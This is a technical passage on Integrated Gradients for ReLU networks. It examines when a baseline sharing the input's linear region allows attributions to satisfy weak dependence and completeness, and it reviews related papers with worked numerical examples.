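Suppose the network computes $w \cdot x + b$ around the input $x$ and $w' \cdot x' + b'$ around the baseline $x'$. The change in output is then

$$f(x) - f(x') = (w \cdot x - w' \cdot x') + (b - b').$$

Anyone who knows the gradients at both ends can work out the first bracket, but the gradients contain no information about the second. The impossibility proof relies on that missing information. If both points lie in one linear region, then $w = w'$ and $b = b'$, which leaves

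$$f(x) - f(x') = w \cdot (x - x').$$

The constant has cancelled, so the $n$ numbers in $w$ are enough to recover the change in output, and an attribution also consists of exactly $n$ numbers. If the straight path also stays inside the region, the gradient is $w$ at every point on it. The average gradient is therefore $w$, and IG gives feature $i$ the attribution $w_i(x_i - x_i')$.

The continuous example from the previous section was

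$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 3x_2 + 2\max(0,\ x_1 - x_2 - 1).$$

If we move the baseline from $(0,0)$ to $(3,1)$, where the unit is on and the output is 8, the formula $3x_1 + x_2 - 2$ holds along the whole path to each of the three inputs.

| Input | Displacement | Average gradient | IG | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(4, 2)$ | $(1, 1)$ | $(3, 1)$ | $(3, 1)$ | 4 |
| $(6, 2)$ | $(3, 1)$ | $(3, 1)$ | $(9, 1)$ | 10 |
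| $(5, 3.75)$ | $(2, 2.75)$ | $(3, 1)$ | $(6, 2.75)$ | 8.75 |

Lowering the unit's threshold from 1 to 1/2, as in the previous section, now raises the output at the baseline from 8 to 9. The output at the input also rises by 1, so the change in output stays at 4.

The new baseline also removes the odd result at $(5, 3.75)$, where IG had ranked $x_2$ first. The average gradient is now the same for all three inputs, as weak dependence requires, but the attributions still vary. Feature $x_1$ receives 75% of the total at $(4,2)$, 90% at $(6,2)$ and 69% at $(5, 3.75)$.

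Even the ranking of the features can change inside the region. At $(3.1, 1.6)$ the unit is on and the displacement from the baseline is $(0.1, 0.6)$, so IG gives $(0.3, 0.6)$. $x_2$ therefore ranks above $x_1$, although the output is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ everywhere on the path.

### Lemma 1 and the missing displacement

Yang and colleagues state in Lemma 1 that a path method satisfies weak dependence if the baseline comes from a neighbourhood of the input "with the same interval endpoints". In the proof, they write the attribution as a gradient times the displacement, where the gradient is constant because the baseline, path and input lie in one region. They then say that "the variation x−x′ can be omitted" because $x$ and $x'$ both belong to that region.

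That last step is wrong. Points in the same linear region have the same gradient, but the distance between them can vary. The inputs in the table all share a region with their baseline, and their displacements from it are $(1,1)$, $(3,1)$ and $(2, 2.75)$.

The linear function $2x$ from the previous section is an even simpler counterexample. It has only one region, yet IG still violates weak dependence. Yang and colleagues are therefore wrong to explain the violation under the usual baselines by saying that IG's path generally passes through other regions.

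The lemma might hold if "the same interval endpoints" meant that the displacement from baseline to input is the same for every input. Yang and colleagues do not explain the phrase, but their example fits this reading. They use Srinivas and Fleuret's discontinuous function, which equals $3x_1 + x_2$ where both features exceed 1. For the inputs $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(4, 4)$, they report the attribution $\epsilon(3, 1)$, where $\epsilon$ is a scaling factor.

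To obtain this with one value of $\epsilon$, the displacement must be $(\epsilon, \epsilon)$ at both inputs, so we need two baselines. For $\epsilon = 0.25$, these are $(1.25, 1.25)$ and $(3.75, 3.75)$, and IG is $(0.75, 0.25)$ at both inputs. If we instead use the baseline $(1.25, 1.25)$ for both, IG is $(0.75, 0.25)$ at $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(8.25, 2.75)$ at $(4, 4)$. The ratio of the two attributions is still 3 to 1, but only because the baseline and both inputs lie on the diagonal. With the baseline $(1.2, 1.4)$, which is in the same region, IG is $(0.9, 0.1)$ at the first input and $(8.4, 2.6)$ at the second, so the ratio is 9 at the first and about 3.2 at the second.

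### No fixed baseline can work

A different attribution method would not rescue the lemma as long as the baseline stays fixed and the attributions must add up. As the previous section noted, attributions that stay the same throughout a region have a constant sum. If $U$ is a linear region and $x'$ a fixed baseline, the sum form of completeness then requires, for every $x$ in $U$,

$$f(x) = f(x') + \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i .$$

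This is possible only if $f$ is constant on $U$.

The proof makes no assumptions about gradients or paths, and it holds whether or not the baseline is in $U$. Averaging over a fixed set of baselines doesn't avoid the problem, because it only replaces $f(x')$ with the mean output over that set, which is also a constant. In the example, the attributions at the three inputs have to sum to 4, 10 and 8.75, so they can't be the same at all three.

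A flat region avoids this conflict but does not guarantee weak dependence. For example, $f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$ equals 1 wherever $x_1 + x_2 > 1$. From the baseline $(0,0)$, IG gives $(1/2, 1/2)$ at the input $(1,1)$ and $(3/4, 1/4)$ at $(3,1)$. The attributions sum to 1 at both inputs, but their split between the features depends on the direction of the path. If the baseline also lies in the flat region and the path stays there, all attributions are zero and both properties hold.

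### Two repairs

One solution is to report the gradient $w$, which satisfies weak dependence, and require only the recoverable form of completeness. For the input $(6,2)$, multiplying each component of the gradient by the corresponding displacement from the baseline and summing gives $3 \times 3 + 1 \times 1 = 10$, the change in output.

The exception in Srinivas and Fleuret's proof permits this. But the result is just the gradient at the input, which takes a single evaluation and needs no path. It measures how steeply the output responds to each feature. Finding how much each feature contributed still requires multiplying the gradient by the displacement, and the products again vary from input to input.

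The other repair keeps the sum form but moves the baseline with the input, so that $x' = x - d$ for a fixed displacement $d$. If the segment from $x'$ to $x$ stays in the region, IG gives feature $i$ the attribution $w_i d_i$, which is the same for every such input. The attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x - d)$. This does not contradict the proof above, because the output at the baseline now changes with $x$.

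With $d = (0.5, 0.5)$, the inputs $(4,2)$, $(6,2)$ and $(5, 3.75)$ have baselines $(3.5, 1.5)$, $(5.5, 1.5)$ and $(4.5, 3.25)$. IG is $(1.5, 0.5)$ for all three, which is $\epsilon(3,1)$ with $\epsilon = 0.5$. The output changes by 2 in each case.

The choice of $d$ now matters as much as the choice of baseline did. With $d = (0.1, 0.5)$, IG is $(0.3, 0.5)$ throughout the region, so $x_2$ always ranks first. Equal steps in all features give the same ranking as the gradient, but, as with the serial cost method, whether steps are equal depends on the units.

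If the region $U$ is bounded, subtracting any fixed nonzero displacement $d$ moves some inputs out of it. Otherwise, $x - d$ would lie in $U$ for every $x$ in $U$, as would $x - 2d$, $x - 3d$ and so on, so $U$ would extend infinitely far. In the example, diagonal steps never leave the region because it is unbounded and its border runs parallel to the diagonal.

We could shorten the step for inputs near a border. The attributions would then keep their 3 to 1 ratio, but their size would again depend on the input. Dividing them by the length of the step removes that dependence and, with equal steps, gives the gradient.

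### A straight path can leave the region

So far every path has stayed in the region of its endpoints. A shared linear region does not ensure this, because linear regions need not be convex. Consider

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + \max(0,\ 1 - |x_1| - |x_2|).$$

The second term is a pyramid of height 1 over the diamond $|x_1| + |x_2| < 1$. Outside the diamond, the output is $x_1$. This outside area is connected, so it forms a single linear region with a hole in the middle.

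Take the baseline $(-1.5, -1)$ and the input $(1, 1.5)$. Both lie outside the diamond, and the output rises from $-1.5$ to 1. If the gradient were $(1, 0)$ all the way, IG would be $(2.5, 0)$. But the straight path enters the diamond at $(-0.75, -0.25)$ and leaves it at $(0.25, 0.75)$:

| Part of the path | Fraction of the path | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the diamond | 0.6 | $(1, 0)$ |
| Inside, $x_1 < 0$ and $x_2 < 0$ | 0.1 | $(2, 1)$ |
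| Inside, $x_1 < 0$ and $x_2 > 0$ | 0.2 | $(2, -1)$ |
| Inside, $x_1 > 0$ and $x_2 > 0$ | 0.1 | $(0, -1)$ |

The average gradient is $(1.2, -0.2)$. Both displacements are 2.5, so the IG attributions are $(3, -0.5)$. IG gives $x_2$ a negative attribution, although $x_2$ has no effect on the output anywhere in the region that contains the baseline and the input.

The constant still cancels, because this only requires the same formula to hold at both ends. The gradient at the input multiplied by the displacement still sums to 2.5, as does IG, so comparing the total with the change in output doesn't reveal that the path left the region.

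Changing one feature at a time gives $(2.5, 0)$ in either order here, because those paths go around the diamond or touch only its corners. In other regions, the straight line stays inside but a path that changes one feature at a time can leave. In the continuous example, with baseline $(3,1)$ and input $(5, 3.75)$, raising $x_2$ first switches the unit off and gives $(2.5, 6.25)$ instead of IG's $(6, 2.75)$. All paths that stay inside a region give the same attributions, because the slope in feature $i$ is always $w_i$ and the feature's total change is always $x_i - x_i'$.

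### Comparing activation patterns

For the straight path, it is enough that baseline and input lie in the same activation region, because activation regions are convex.

To check whether the baseline and input share a linear region, one can run the network on both and compare which units are on. If the same units are on, then apart from exact ties, IG equals the gradient at the input times the displacement from the baseline, so one gradient replaces the usual sum over many steps.

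In the diamond example, a network can compute $|x_1|$ as $\max(0, x_1) + \max(0, -x_1)$, and $|x_2|$ likewise. At the baseline both features are negative, so the units for $-x_1$ and $-x_2$ are on. At the input both are positive, so the units for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are on instead, and all four first-layer units have switched. The unit that computes the pyramid is off at both points, so someone who compared only that unit would miss the change in the first layer.

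The check also works for other networks, with small changes. Hanin and Rolnick prove that activation regions are convex for every piecewise-linear activation function, including the leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope instead of a flat part. For these functions, we compare which linear piece each unit is on at the baseline and at the input. If the network has max-pooling, we also compare which value is largest in each pooling window.

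The check can give a misleading result when a unit receives exactly zero. Stargalla and colleagues note that some activation regions are closed, so they include their borders. For example, the maximum written as $x_2 + \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ has one unit, which receives 0 at both $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and counts as off at both. The patterns match, but the path between the two points runs along the border. We should therefore also confirm that no unit receives exactly zero at the input.

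The gradient can stay the same even when the baseline and input have different activation patterns. The network $1 + \max(0, x-1) - \max(0, 1-x)$ computes $x$ everywhere, but its pattern at 0 differs from its pattern at 2. The check may therefore reject baselines that would have been fine.

Looking at the output along the path cannot replace comparing the units. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) point out in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* that the output can follow a straight line even where the gradient is not constant. For example, $|x_1| - |x_2|$ is 0 along the segment from $(-1,-1)$ to $(3,3)$, but its gradient is $(-1, 1)$ on the first quarter and $(1, -1)$ on the rest. IG is therefore $(2, -2)$, while the gradient at the input times the displacement is $(4, -4)$.

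### Cutting a path into pieces

If the patterns differ, we can still apply the formula for a shared region to one piece of the path at a time. Sotoudeh and Thakur compute IG exactly this way. Along a straight path, the value that each first-layer unit receives is a linear function of $t$, so it changes sign at most once, and they can find where by solving a linear equation. They cut the path at all these points. Within each piece the first layer acts linearly, so they can find the cuts for the second layer in the same way, and so on through the network. For each final piece, they multiply the gradient by the displacement across the piece, and then they add up the results.

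Their illustration is a small network that scores loan applications from age and income. The score is

$$\max(0,\ -1.7 \times \text{age} + \text{income} + 3),$$

with income in thousands of dollars. Take a 20-year-old who earns 30 as the baseline and a 30-year-old who earns 50 as the input. The unit receives $-1$ at the start and 2 at the end, so it switches on after a third of the path. The rest of the path covers $6\tfrac23$ years and $13\tfrac13$ thousand dollars. Multiplying by the slopes $-1.7$ and 1 gives about $-11.3$ for age and 13.3 for income, which sum to the final score of 2.

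Real networks need many more pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur examined three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, using a black image as the baseline. The exact method took about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 gradients per image on average, one for each piece. These averages exclude some images for which the approximate method needed more than 1,000 steps. A black baseline is thus many activation regions away from a typical input.

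They also measured how far the usual approximation is from the exact value. With just enough steps for the total to match the change in output, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, the attributions were off by 25%, 24% and 45% on average. The total matched anyway because errors in different features largely cancelled. Getting reliably within 5% of the exact attributions took between 137 and 269 steps on average with the standard sum, and between 92 and 223 with the trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at both ends of each step.

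### Networks without biases

The other exception is a network without biases, where $b - b'$ also vanishes, even if baseline and input lie in different regions. The constant in each region's formula is a combination of the network's biases, so without them it is zero everywhere, and the output at any input is $f(x) = w \cdot x$.

Removing the bias from the continuous example gives

$$h(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 3x_2 + 2\max(0,\ x_1 - x_2).$$

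At $(4,2)$ the gradient is $(3,1)$ and the output is $3 \times 4 + 2 = 14$. At $(1,3)$ the gradient is $(1,3)$ and the output is $1 + 9 = 10$. Although these points lie in different regions, the two gradients determine the output difference of 4. In bias-free ReLU networks, the gradient therefore satisfies weak dependence and the recoverable form of completeness for every pair of inputs where it exists.

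IG simplifies only if the baseline is zero or lies on the ray from zero through the input. Multiplying the input by $k > 0$ multiplies the value that every unit receives by $k$, so no unit switches. The whole ray through $x$, apart from zero itself, lies in one activation region and has one gradient. Hence

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, 0) = x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

The right-hand side is an older method called input times gradient. The equality generally fails for a baseline off the ray. From $(1,3)$ to $(4,2)$, IG for $h$ averages the gradients $(1,3)$ and $(3,1)$ with equal weight and gives $(6, -2)$. The gradient at the input times the displacement is $(9, -1)$, which sums to 8 instead of 4.

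The formula for a zero baseline is a limiting case of the formula for a shared region. The baseline $\epsilon x$, with a small $\epsilon > 0$, lies in the same activation region as $x$, so IG gives feature $i$ the attribution $(1 - \epsilon)\, x_i w_i$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks to 0, the baseline approaches zero and the attribution approaches $x_i w_i$.

Zero is usually not in the input's region. Every activation region with an interior is a cone with its tip at zero, so zero lies on the border of all of them unless the network has only one. Every unit receives 0 at the zero baseline and counts as off, so the pattern check reports a mismatch whenever any unit is on at the input. The mismatch is harmless because a single endpoint does not affect an integral.

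Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove the formula with the same kind of limit. They also cover functions with $f(kx) = k^p f(x)$, where $p \ge 1$. For these functions, IG from zero is input times gradient divided by $p$. For $x_1x_2$, where $p = 2$, this gives $(1/2, 1/2)$ at $(1,1)$, which matches the integral.

Removing the bias does not make IG constant within a region:

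| Input | IG from zero with the bias | IG from zero without the bias |
|---|---|---|
| $(4, 2)$ | $(8, 4)$ | $(12, 2)$ |
| $(6, 2)$ | $(15, 3)$ | $(18, 2)$ |
| $(5, 3.75)$ | $(7, 9.75)$ | $(15, 3.75)$ |

Without the bias, $x_1$ ranks first by attribution at all three inputs, which matches the gradient $(3,1)$. But its attribution is 6, 9 and 4 times that of $x_2$, while its gradient is only 3 times as large. The proof above applies here because zero is a fixed baseline.

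Hesse and colleagues propose an axiom that contradicts weak dependence in these networks. It requires that multiplying both input and baseline by a non-negative number multiply the attributions by the same number, which they argue makes attributions more predictable. With a zero baseline, doubling the input must then double its attributions. But $x$ and $2x$ lie in the same region, so weak dependence requires their attributions to be equal, and both requirements can hold only if the attributions are zero.

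### What removing the biases costs

Hesse and colleagues trained three well-known image networks, each with and without biases, on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They measured top-5 accuracy, the share of test images whose correct category is among the network's five highest-scoring categories. They also measured how far input times gradient differs from IG with a zero baseline, as a percentage of IG's attribution for each feature, and averaged these percentages.

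| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without | Difference from IG with biases | Difference from IG without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Removing the biases lowers accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Hesse and colleagues were surprised that the loss was so small, because earlier work had described biases as important for performance. They suspect that the layers learn to compensate. Removing the biases also made almost no difference to a small network that used 118 medical attributes to predict whether a person would be alive ten years later.

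They say the remaining difference from IG comes from numerical approximation of the integral. The number of steps can hardly be the cause, because every sampled gradient on the ray should be the same. More likely sources are rounding or a sample taken at zero, where software sets the derivative of every ReLU to 0.

The practical gain is speed. On a bias-free AlexNet, input times gradient used one gradient instead of IG's 128 and scored almost the same in four tests that blur out pixels in order of importance. Since the two methods are mathematically equal on this network, the matching scores confirm the calculation but add no evidence that the attributions are good.

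Speed matters most when engineers penalize unwanted attributions during training, because they must then recompute the attributions at every step. Expected Gradients is a variant of IG that averages over baselines drawn from the data. In the medical task, it needed about 32 baselines to match input times gradient on the bias-free network. Training a ResNet-50 with that many baselines took about 130 times as long per step.

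In a bias-free network, multiplying an image by a positive number multiplies all class scores by that number, so changing the contrast this way does not change the ranking of the classes. When Hesse and colleagues reduced the contrast of the test images, the accuracy of the bias-free AlexNet stayed the same, while that of the ordinary one fell sharply.

The same property limits what such a network can compute. Its output is zero at zero and changes in proportion to distance along any ray from there. The network therefore cannot saturate along the path from zero, and it cannot compute $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises and then levels off. The choice of baseline is also limited, since only zero and points on the ray to the input give the simple formula. Hesse and colleagues recommend testing whether a given model can do without biases before relying on the method.

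Later image networks show a similar loss of accuracy. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) describes networks that have no biases and are designed to be inherently interpretable. After 90 passes through the training data, they were at most 2 percentage points less accurate than standard networks, and the gap disappeared when the standard networks also had no biases. The gap was larger for ConvNeXt networks, which have a training procedure designed specifically for them.

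Many large language models also leave out biases in their linear layers, but this exception does not apply to them. The argument only holds for a network whose output doubles when its input doubles, and other parts of a language model lack this property. For example, Swish, a common activation function, multiplies $z$ by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on $z$. At $z = 2$ its output is about 1.76, but its slope times $z$ is about 2.18.

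In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) tested whether multiplying the gradients by the input reproduces the outputs of several families of open models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. Ordinary gradients did not reproduce them, but when he treated the nonlinear factors in the activation functions, attention and normalization as constants, the relative error fell to about one in a million at standard precision. These modified gradients reproduce the output only at the input where he computed them, not at nearby inputs, so there is no linear region that could contain a baseline.

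## Whether the baseline must be in the same region

If baseline and input share a linear region, one number per feature is enough to recover the change in output. Srinivas and Fleuret treat this as an exception to their impossibility result, but it can also serve as an argument about where to put the baseline:

1. An attribution should stay the same throughout a linear region (weak dependence).
2. The attributions, together with the baseline and the input, should determine the change in output (completeness in its recoverable form).
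3. An attribution consists of one number per feature.
4. The network has biases.
5. Therefore the baseline must lie in the same linear region as the input.

The baseline does not strictly have to be in the same region, since one in another region would work if the constant $b$ happened to be the same there. The argument also assumes, as the impossibility proof does, that attributions vary continuously with $w$ and $b$. With these corrections, the conclusion follows. A fixed baseline lies in only one region, so inputs in other regions need other baselines. Someone comparing two loan applicants from different regions would see each explained relative to a different reference applicant.

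### The premises and their critics

Yang and colleagues accept the conclusion and build their method on it. Srinivas and Fleuret avoid it by dropping the limit of one number per feature, since their full-gradients also include the biases' contributions. Hesse and colleagues avoid it by training networks without biases.

Sundararajan and colleagues never require weak dependence, and their saturation example is evidence against it. If an attribution depends only on the formula at the input, it cannot reflect a feature's contribution to a rise in output that happened elsewhere. Other critics reject completeness because they doubt that attributions should have to account for the change in output.

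Srinivas and Fleuret connect weak dependence with a local idea of importance, based on the effect of changing a feature. They connect completeness with a global idea, based on the size of a feature's numerical contribution to the output. They find both intuitive, and any map that respects only one of them counter-intuitive.

But the two ideas describe different ways a feature can matter, and a feature can matter in one way and not the other. There is no need to express both with a single number. For example, a tap that has filled a bath to the brim supplied all the water, but opening it further does not raise the level.

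### What a baseline in the same region costs

If the path stays inside one region, IG is just the gradient at the input times the displacement from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced averaging along the path to deal with saturation, but the gradient is constant inside one region, so averaging has no effect there.

In their network $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, every baseline above 1 is in the same region as the input 2, and IG gives an attribution of 0 from each of them, as it did from 1.5. Sensitivity(a) holds only because the output is the same at the baseline and the input.

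When the baseline and input are in the same region, Sensitivity(a) does not distinguish IG from the gradient either. If the two points differ only in feature $i$ and their outputs differ, then $w_i$ is nonzero, so the gradient at the input also satisfies the axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues had used this axiom to rule out plain gradients.

The loss is worst when several features each suffice for the result. Suppose a fraud detector computes $1 - \max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$ and both warning signs are present, so the input is $(1,1)$. Either sign alone would have raised the output to 1. IG gives each sign 1/2 from the baseline $(0,0)$ but gives both zero from any baseline in the flat region, so those attributions don't explain why the detector flagged the payment.

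If the region is not flat, a baseline inside it explains part of the output. The continuous example $x_1 + 3x_2 + 2\max(0, x_1 - x_2 - 1)$ has the output 12 at $(4,2)$:

| Baseline | In the input's region? | IG | Change in output | Share of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | no | $(8, 4)$ | 12 | 100% |
| $(1, -1)$ | yes | $(9, 3)$ | 12 | 100% |
| $(3, 1)$ | yes | $(3, 1)$ | 4 | 33% |
| $(3.9, 1.9)$ | yes | $(0.3, 0.1)$ | 0.4 | 3% |

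The displacement in the last row is $(0.1, 0.1)$. Halving it would also halve the change in output, so when the baseline is very close to the input, the attributions account for almost none of the output.

The baseline $(1,-1)$ is in the same region as the input but not close to it. Its output is 0, so the attributions from it account for the input's entire output of 12. But $(1,-1)$ is hard to see as a neutral starting point, and negative values make no sense if the features are quantities such as income or age. With non-negative features, the output in this region always exceeds 1, so the attributions from any baseline there account for less than 11 of the 12.

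### Questions about the model near the input

There is also a case against distant baselines. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that attributions computed from such a baseline may give no information about how a model behaves near the input. They are concerned with questions such as whether a loan applicant should raise or lower a figure to get a better score, or whether a model reacts to a watermark on an X-ray.

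They treat such a question as a statistical test. A user sees the attribution of one feature and chooses between two hypotheses about how the output changes when that feature moves by at most $\delta$, for example that the output rises or that it falls. The test's two success rates are how often the user keeps the first hypothesis when it is true and how often the user rejects it when it is false. Each rate is for the worst case among the models that fit the true hypothesis. Tossing a coin instead of using the attribution gives rates that sum to 1, and the theorem states that no rule based on a complete and linear attribution method can achieve a higher sum.

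"Linear" here means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. IG is complete and linear, and so is SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. The theorem has two further conditions:

- In the feature concerned, the baseline differs from the input by more than $\delta$. If the user averages over many baselines, some of them must do so.
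- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour within $\delta$ of the input with piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks meet this condition if the behaviour near the input is piecewise linear too.

The proof uses models that depend on only one feature. By completeness, that feature's attribution is $f(x) - f(x')$. In a rich class, $f$ can take any value at the baseline, however it behaves near the input, so any attribution can accompany any local behaviour. For example, with baseline 0 and input 1, every complete method gives attribution 0 to $|x - \tfrac12|$, which is increasing at the input, to $-|x - \tfrac12|$, which is decreasing there, and to the constant function 0.

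Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that complete and linear methods cannot even come close to weak dependence. If they did, a user could learn something about the weights in the input's region from the attributions, and so do better than guessing.

Moving the baseline to 0.6 separates the three functions, because the attributions are then 0.4, −0.4 and 0. But an attribution of 0.4 does not by itself determine the slope at the input, since it could also come from a function that climbs steeply from 0.6 to 0.8 and then falls. The user also has to know that the function does not bend between baseline and input, which comparing activation patterns can show. Dividing the attribution by the displacement then gives the slope at the input, which is just the gradient.

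Bilodeau and colleagues also claim that the gradient can always show whether a model reacts to a feature, if $\delta$ is small enough. They state this as though one $\delta$ would work for all models, but how small $\delta$ has to be depends on the model, because a model can be flat at the input and rise steeply a tiny distance away.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) generalizes this weakness, concluding that an explanation at a single point reveals nothing tangible about a complex model unless one assumes that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. It recommends providing more information than the explanation at one point. A baseline shown to share the input's activation region would provide some of that information, because the gradient is then the same along the whole segment between them.

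### Averages and experiments

A worst-case theorem does not establish how often attributions mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore consider the models $ax^n - x$ at the input $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that a complete and linear attribution differs in sign from the slope in more than a quarter of cases if the mean of $x^n$ over the baselines lies between 1/2 and 1.

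That condition is not sufficient. When $n = 2$ and the user averages over the baselines −0.8 and 0.8, the mean of $x^2$ is 0.64 and the attribution is $0.36a - 1$. The slope at the input is $2a - 1$, so the signs differ when $a$ lies between 0.5 and about 2.78, which happens in 31% of cases. The single baseline 0.8 has the same mean of $x^2$, but the attribution is $0.36a - 0.2$, and the signs differ in only 2% of cases. The result holds if the baselines average to zero, but it can fail badly for a single baseline close to the input.

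Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They tested how well attribution methods could be used to infer what happens to the output when one feature moves by up to 10% of its range. IG and SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every case. On some of the tabular datasets, local methods did much better: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a linear model to the outputs at perturbed inputs). On images, every method's results were close to guessing.

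The result for images does not support using nearby baselines. When the input and baseline are in the same region, IG depends only on the gradient and the displacement between them, so it was unlikely to do better than the gradient, which also failed.

For the tables, part of IG's failure may come from how the test uses the attributions. One of the two baselines was the average of the data. A feature below its average has a negative displacement, so a positive slope gives it a negative attribution. The test uses a high attribution as the sign that raising a feature would help, so with this baseline it would often give the wrong answer even for a linear model. The other baseline, which generally gave better results, set each feature to its lowest value, so no displacement could be negative.

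Bilodeau and colleagues suggest answering questions about a model's behaviour near an input by evaluating the model many times there. If the output never changes faster than the input, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect, with over 90% probability, whether a 5% change in ten pixels can move the output by more than 1%.

### A neighbourhood for every explanation

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular explanation methods all approximate the network by a linear model over some set of inputs, called a neighbourhood. The methods differ in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure the error.

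For IG with a zero baseline, the neighbourhood is the segment from zero to the input. The average gradient is the list of weights that best matches the network's slopes along that segment, because the mean of several numbers has the smallest average squared distance from them. For the plain gradient, the neighbourhood is only the input itself.

On this view, choosing a baseline means choosing where the approximation should be accurate. In the continuous example at $(4,2)$, the gradient is $(3,1)$ and the average gradient from zero is $(2,2)$. If $x_1$ rises by 0.1, the output rises by 0.3, which matches the gradient's estimate, while the average gradient gives 0.2. If both features drop to zero, the output falls by 12, which matches the average gradient's estimate, while the gradient gives 14.

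Han and colleagues prove that no explanation is best everywhere. However accurate a linear approximation is in one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least as large as the largest error of the best linear approximation to the whole network. They prove this by finding an input where the explanation does badly and building a neighbourhood that contains it. The theorem is therefore not very surprising, and it gives no reason to prefer nearby baselines to distant ones, or the reverse. But it undermines the demand that everyone use a baseline in the input's region, because that demand fixes the neighbourhood before anyone has said what the explanation is for.

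Their experiments show that the best method depends on the purpose. They trained a network to estimate life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, and used each method to find the features that mattered least. When they set those features to zero, IG and the other methods that compare the input with zero did best. When they added random noise to the features instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best. In each test, the methods that did best were those whose neighbourhood resembled the changes made to the features.

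Han and colleagues recommend one requirement, that an explanation of a linear model should return its weights. IG with a zero baseline fails this requirement because it returns $w_i x_i$. They suggest omitting the multiplication by the input, which leaves the average gradient. The attributions then no longer add up to the change in output, so Han and colleagues are willing to give up the sum form of completeness.

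### The saturated end of the path

A distant baseline is supposed to solve saturation by including the part of the path where the output changes. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, tested whether that part dominates the result. They used 2,500 ImageNet photographs, three well-known networks and a baseline of zeros. They split each path where the change in output first exceeded 90% of its total, and computed IG separately for the two parts.

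By completeness, the attributions from the late part sum to only 10% of the change. Individually, however, they were usually larger than those from the early part. To compare the sizes, Miglani and colleagues squared the attributions in each part, added them up and took the square root:

| Network | Position of the cut along the path | Size of the late attributions relative to the early ones |
|---|---|---|
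| Inception-v3 | 28% | 2.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 38% | 1.8 |
| VGG-19 | 49% | 1.7 |

Large attributions can have a small sum because positive and negative ones cancel. Consider

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min\big(x_1,\ 1 + 3(x_1 - x_2)\big)$$

with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(4,4)$. Along the path, the output rises from 0 to 1 in the first quarter and then stays at 1. The gradient is $(1,0)$ in the first quarter and $(3,-3)$ afterwards. The first quarter contributes $(1,0)$ and the rest contributes $(9,-9)$, so IG is $(10,-9)$. Nearly all of both attributions comes from the stretch where the output does not move.

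This is a stronger objection to nearby baselines than to distant ones. The saturated part of the path is next to the input, and a baseline in the input's region keeps only that part. In the example, the baseline $(3,3)$ gives $(3,-3)$ and leaves out the entire rise from 0 to 1.

The early part also did better in a test of how well attributions rank pixels. Miglani and colleagues deleted pixels from the highest-ranked down, then from the lowest-ranked up, and measured the gap between the two output curves. A larger gap indicates a better ranking. For Inception-v3 the gap was 0.28 with the early part, 0.25 with the whole path and 0.16 with the late part, and the order was the same for the other two networks. However, they deleted pixels by setting them to zero, which was also their baseline, and Han and colleagues' experiments suggest that such a test favours methods that compare the input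 with zero. The late part also usually covers much more than a single region, so the test is weak evidence about baselines right next to the input.

Other researchers have also blamed the saturated stretch for noisy attributions. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) finds higher-quality gradients where the output changes quickly, and proposes a path integral that concentrates on that part. *IG2* (2024) changes both the path and the baseline so the path leaves the saturated area sooner. Both methods give more weight to the part of the path that a same-region baseline leaves out.

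### Jumps at the borders

Under weak dependence, an attribution is constant within each region, so it can change only by jumping at a border. In the continuous example, the inputs $(2.99, 2)$ and $(3.01, 2)$ lie on opposite sides of the border. The gradient jumps from $(1,3)$ to $(3,1)$ between them, which reverses the ranking of the features. IG from $(0,0)$ barely changes, from $(2.99, 6)$ to about $(3.07, 5.96)$, because only the last 1% of the path to the second input lies in the new region.

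A baseline that moves with the input can make the jump gradual. With the displacement $(0.1, 0)$, the attribution of $x_1$ rises from 0.1 to 0.3 as $x_1 - x_2$ goes from 1 to 1.1. But throughout that range, the baseline is still in the old region while the input is in the new one, so the transition is gradual only where the same-region condition fails.

IG from a distant baseline can also jump. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that it may fail to be Lipschitz continuous for ReLU networks, so there is no fixed limit on how fast the attributions change as the input moves. In their example, IG for $|x_1 - x_2|$ with baseline $(0,0)$ jumps at the diagonal.

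The baseline in their example lies on the border. If a baseline is not on any hyperplane that contains a border, IG does not jump, because a slightly different path crosses the borders at slightly different points. The attributions may still change quickly. With baseline $(0.1, 0)$ in the same example, the attribution of $x_1$ falls from 0.9 to 0 as the input moves from $(1,1)$ to $(1,1.1)$.

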